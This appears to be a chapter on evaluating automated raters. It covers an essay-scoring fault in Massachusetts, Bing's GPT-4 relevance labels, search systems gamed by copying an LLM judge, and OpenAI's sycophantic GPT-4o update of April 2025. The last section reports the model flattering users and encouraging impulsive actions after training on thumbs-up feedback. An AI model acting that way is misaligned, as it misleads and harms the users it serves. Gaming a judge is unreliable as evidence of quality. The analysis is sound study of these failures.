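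*More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that an AI error led to incorrect scores on about 1,400 of 750,000 essays in 2025. A teacher in Lowell noticed in mid-July that some students' preliminary scores didn't fit their essays. A district official reread three of the essays and found that two scores were off by one and two points, and that the third essay had received 0 out of 7 but deserved a 6. The state's testing contractor investigated and had the affected essays rescored, and the state reported that the problem was resolved in early August. The state also said the error affected an average of one or two students in each of 145 districts, but 1,400 essays would average nearly ten per district.

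Massachusetts blamed a temporary technical issue. If so, this was a software fault, and running the engine as its designers intended would fix the scores. Rerunning it would not fix a failure of validity, in which the engine works as intended but its scores still don't support the decisions based on them. A study of the engine's agreement with people would not have predicted the fault, and the fault is not evidence that the engine measures writing badly when it works. The Texas third-grade results could be either kind of failure.

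It is less clear why the human check didn't catch the fault first. If people read a random 10% of the essays, they should have seen about 140 of the faulty ones. But 140 errors among 75,000 essays would lower the rate of exact agreement by at most 0.2 percentage points, too little to notice in a summary. Someone checking a list of the largest disagreements would probably have spotted the errors. The Lowell official suggested that 10% might be too little human scoring, but a larger sample wouldn't help much if the state looked only at averages.

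### Relevance labels at Bing

Search companies need to know how useful a web page is for a given search, to compare versions of their search engine and to train the system that ranks results. Microsoft's Bing relied heavily on crowd workers to label pages for relevance. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) report in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that Bing has used language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of its offline evaluations since late 2022.

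Thomas and colleagues judged the models against ratings from people who had done the searches themselves and knew what they were looking for, rather than by agreement with crowd workers. The searchers, who were employees, contractors and members of the public, marked results as good, neutral or bad. Their ratings provided about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result to the other. A labeller is correct on a pair if it ranks the preferred result higher.

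| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Cost compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Best crowd workers | 19% higher | 5 times |
| Microsoft employees | 24% higher | 8 times |
| GPT-4 with the best prompt | 28% higher | One twentieth |

This is better evidence than an agreement study could provide, because the model could come closer than the human labellers to what searchers wanted. The main weakness is that outsiders can't check the comparison, because the data are private and the paper gives only relative accuracy for Bing.

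GPT-4's agreement with expert assessors depended heavily on the prompt. On a public collection of searches and documents, Cohen's kappa between the two ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts. Rewording the best prompt without changing what it asked for produced kappas from 0.50 to 0.72, and it was not apparent from the wording which versions would do well. Microsoft could use the searchers' ratings to choose a prompt, but a company without such ratings might easily pick a poor one.

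Microsoft also monitors the labels after choosing a prompt. Every week, trained assessors relabel a sample, and a team investigates any change in how often they disagree with the model. The system also regularly relabels a fixed set of searches, whose labels should stay the same from day to day. Large changes have been rare, and the team has sided with the model as often as with the assessors. Thomas and colleagues say retraining parts of Bing's ranking system on the new labels produced about six months' worth of improvement in one step. They don't say how they measured this. If they used labels from the same model, some of the gain could come from the ranking system learning the model's quirks.

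### When the judge and the system are the same

Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, consider what happens when a search engine uses the same language model that judges its results. Ranking and evaluating results are essentially the same task, since both require predicting how useful a result will be to the searcher. An evaluation is therefore informative only if it predicts this better than the search engine does. In the past, human assessors had the advantage because they could take days and had a full description of what the searcher wanted, while the search engine had to answer within a second using a few keywords. That advantage disappears if the search engine can run the judging model.

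Suppose a judge labels 80% of pages as a searcher would. A search engine that copies the judge gets a perfect score, although it is right about only 80% of pages. A second search engine is right about 90% of pages, and its errors are unrelated to the judge's. It agrees with the judge on only 74% of pages (72% where both are right and 2% where both are wrong), so the evaluation would rank it below the first engine, even though it is more accurate.

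In 2024, the organisers of a public competition for search systems used a language-model judge called UMBRELA. Charles Clarke and Laura Dietz knew this, so they entered a system that reordered its results according to UMBRELA's output, and it scored well.

Thomas and colleagues call a ban on language-model judges a false solution, because the same problem would arise if a doctor helped to sort the results and a similarly qualified doctor assessed them. A ban would also not show whether the human labels were valid. They point out that disagreement between language-model judges and human assessors, which critics often cite, doesn't show who is wrong. They recommend comparing every evaluation, human or automatic, with ratings from real searchers, and improving the evaluation when systems start to reach its ceiling. Another check is to damage the search engine deliberately, for example by switching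 off its spelling correction, and see whether its score falls.

These arguments seem right to me, but some evaluators can apply the remedy much more easily than others. Five of the paper's six authors work at Microsoft, which can collect ratings from its own searchers. A small research group usually can't, so it may need a judge that differs as much as possible from the systems it is testing.

### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

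On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later and described the failure in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI trains its chatbots with several reward signals at once, covering qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI doesn't describe how it turned those clicks into a reward, but it presumably used a model to predict what users would click, because training generates new answers that no user has rated. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy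 in check. It also believes user feedback probably amplified the shift, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Before release, the new version generally did well in automated tests. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users to compare their feedback and usage with those of other users, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. The newsletter Interconnects AI estimates that OpenAI checks on the order of hundreds of signals before a release, yet none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. Within two days of the full release, user feedback and internal monitoring had made the sycophancy clear.

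OpenAI said afterwards that it would:

- add tests for sycophancy to its release process;
- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good;
- give more weight to expert testers, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before its release.

### Was the model of the raters at fault, or the ratings?

If the model of the raters was at fault, it would have overestimated how much users liked the new answers, as the reward model did in OpenAI's 2020 experiment on summaries. The model could also have predicted the clicks correctly, in which case the fault was in the ratings, because the clicks were a poor measure of what OpenAI wanted.

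The user trial suggests that the problem lay in the ratings, because users tried the new version and apparently approved of it. Thomas and colleagues (2026) take the same view. They count a thumbs-up as a first-hand rating, since it comes from a real user with a real need, but not as a valid measure of OpenAI's goals. They compare it with Netflix, where optimising for clicks didn't achieve the goal of keeping subscribers. People may well enjoy being agreed with and still be worse off for it, so even a model that predicted their ratings perfectly would have had this problem.

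The rater model may also have been at fault. The users in the trial may have differed from those who complained later, or people may have liked the flattery at first and tired of it. The update also changed several things at once, including how ChatGPT used its memory of earlier conversations, and OpenAI has not published separate tests of each change. It could compare the clicks its reward predicted for the new answers with the clicks users gave. If users gave far fewer than predicted, that would point to a fault in the rater model. If the prediction was accurate, the remaining explanations would be the choice of rating and the weight OpenAI gave it.

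### What cases from the field can't show

These cases show that systems can fail after passing their tests. People noticed the failures by looking at individual outputs. A teacher recognised that a score didn't fit an essay, districts paid to have tests rescored, and users complained about a chatbot's manner. Averages had given little warning, even in Massachusetts, where the errors were large.

The cases can't show how often rater models fail, because some kinds of error are more likely to be discovered than others. A student whose score is too low may appeal, but one whose score is too high has no reason to, and a Texas appeal couldn't lower the score anyway. Principals at poorer schools may doubt that parents will risk $50 on an appeal, so finding errors there depends more on the district. A chatbot that flatters people slightly less than the April version did might never attract enough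 complaints to prompt an investigation.

Successes also go unreported. A school system whose scores cause no trouble rarely makes the news, and a search company has little reason to publish how it labels pages unless the results are flattering. Three or four well-documented cases therefore can't show whether failures are common or rare.

The random sample in Texas comes closest to providing one. In spring 2024, people scored about 930,000 randomly chosen answers without seeing the engine's scores, and their scores could be lower or higher than the engine's. This gives a good estimate of how often the engine and a human scorer disagree, at least for answers that didn't get an automatic zero. Estimating how often the engine is wrong would require a better standard than one more human score.
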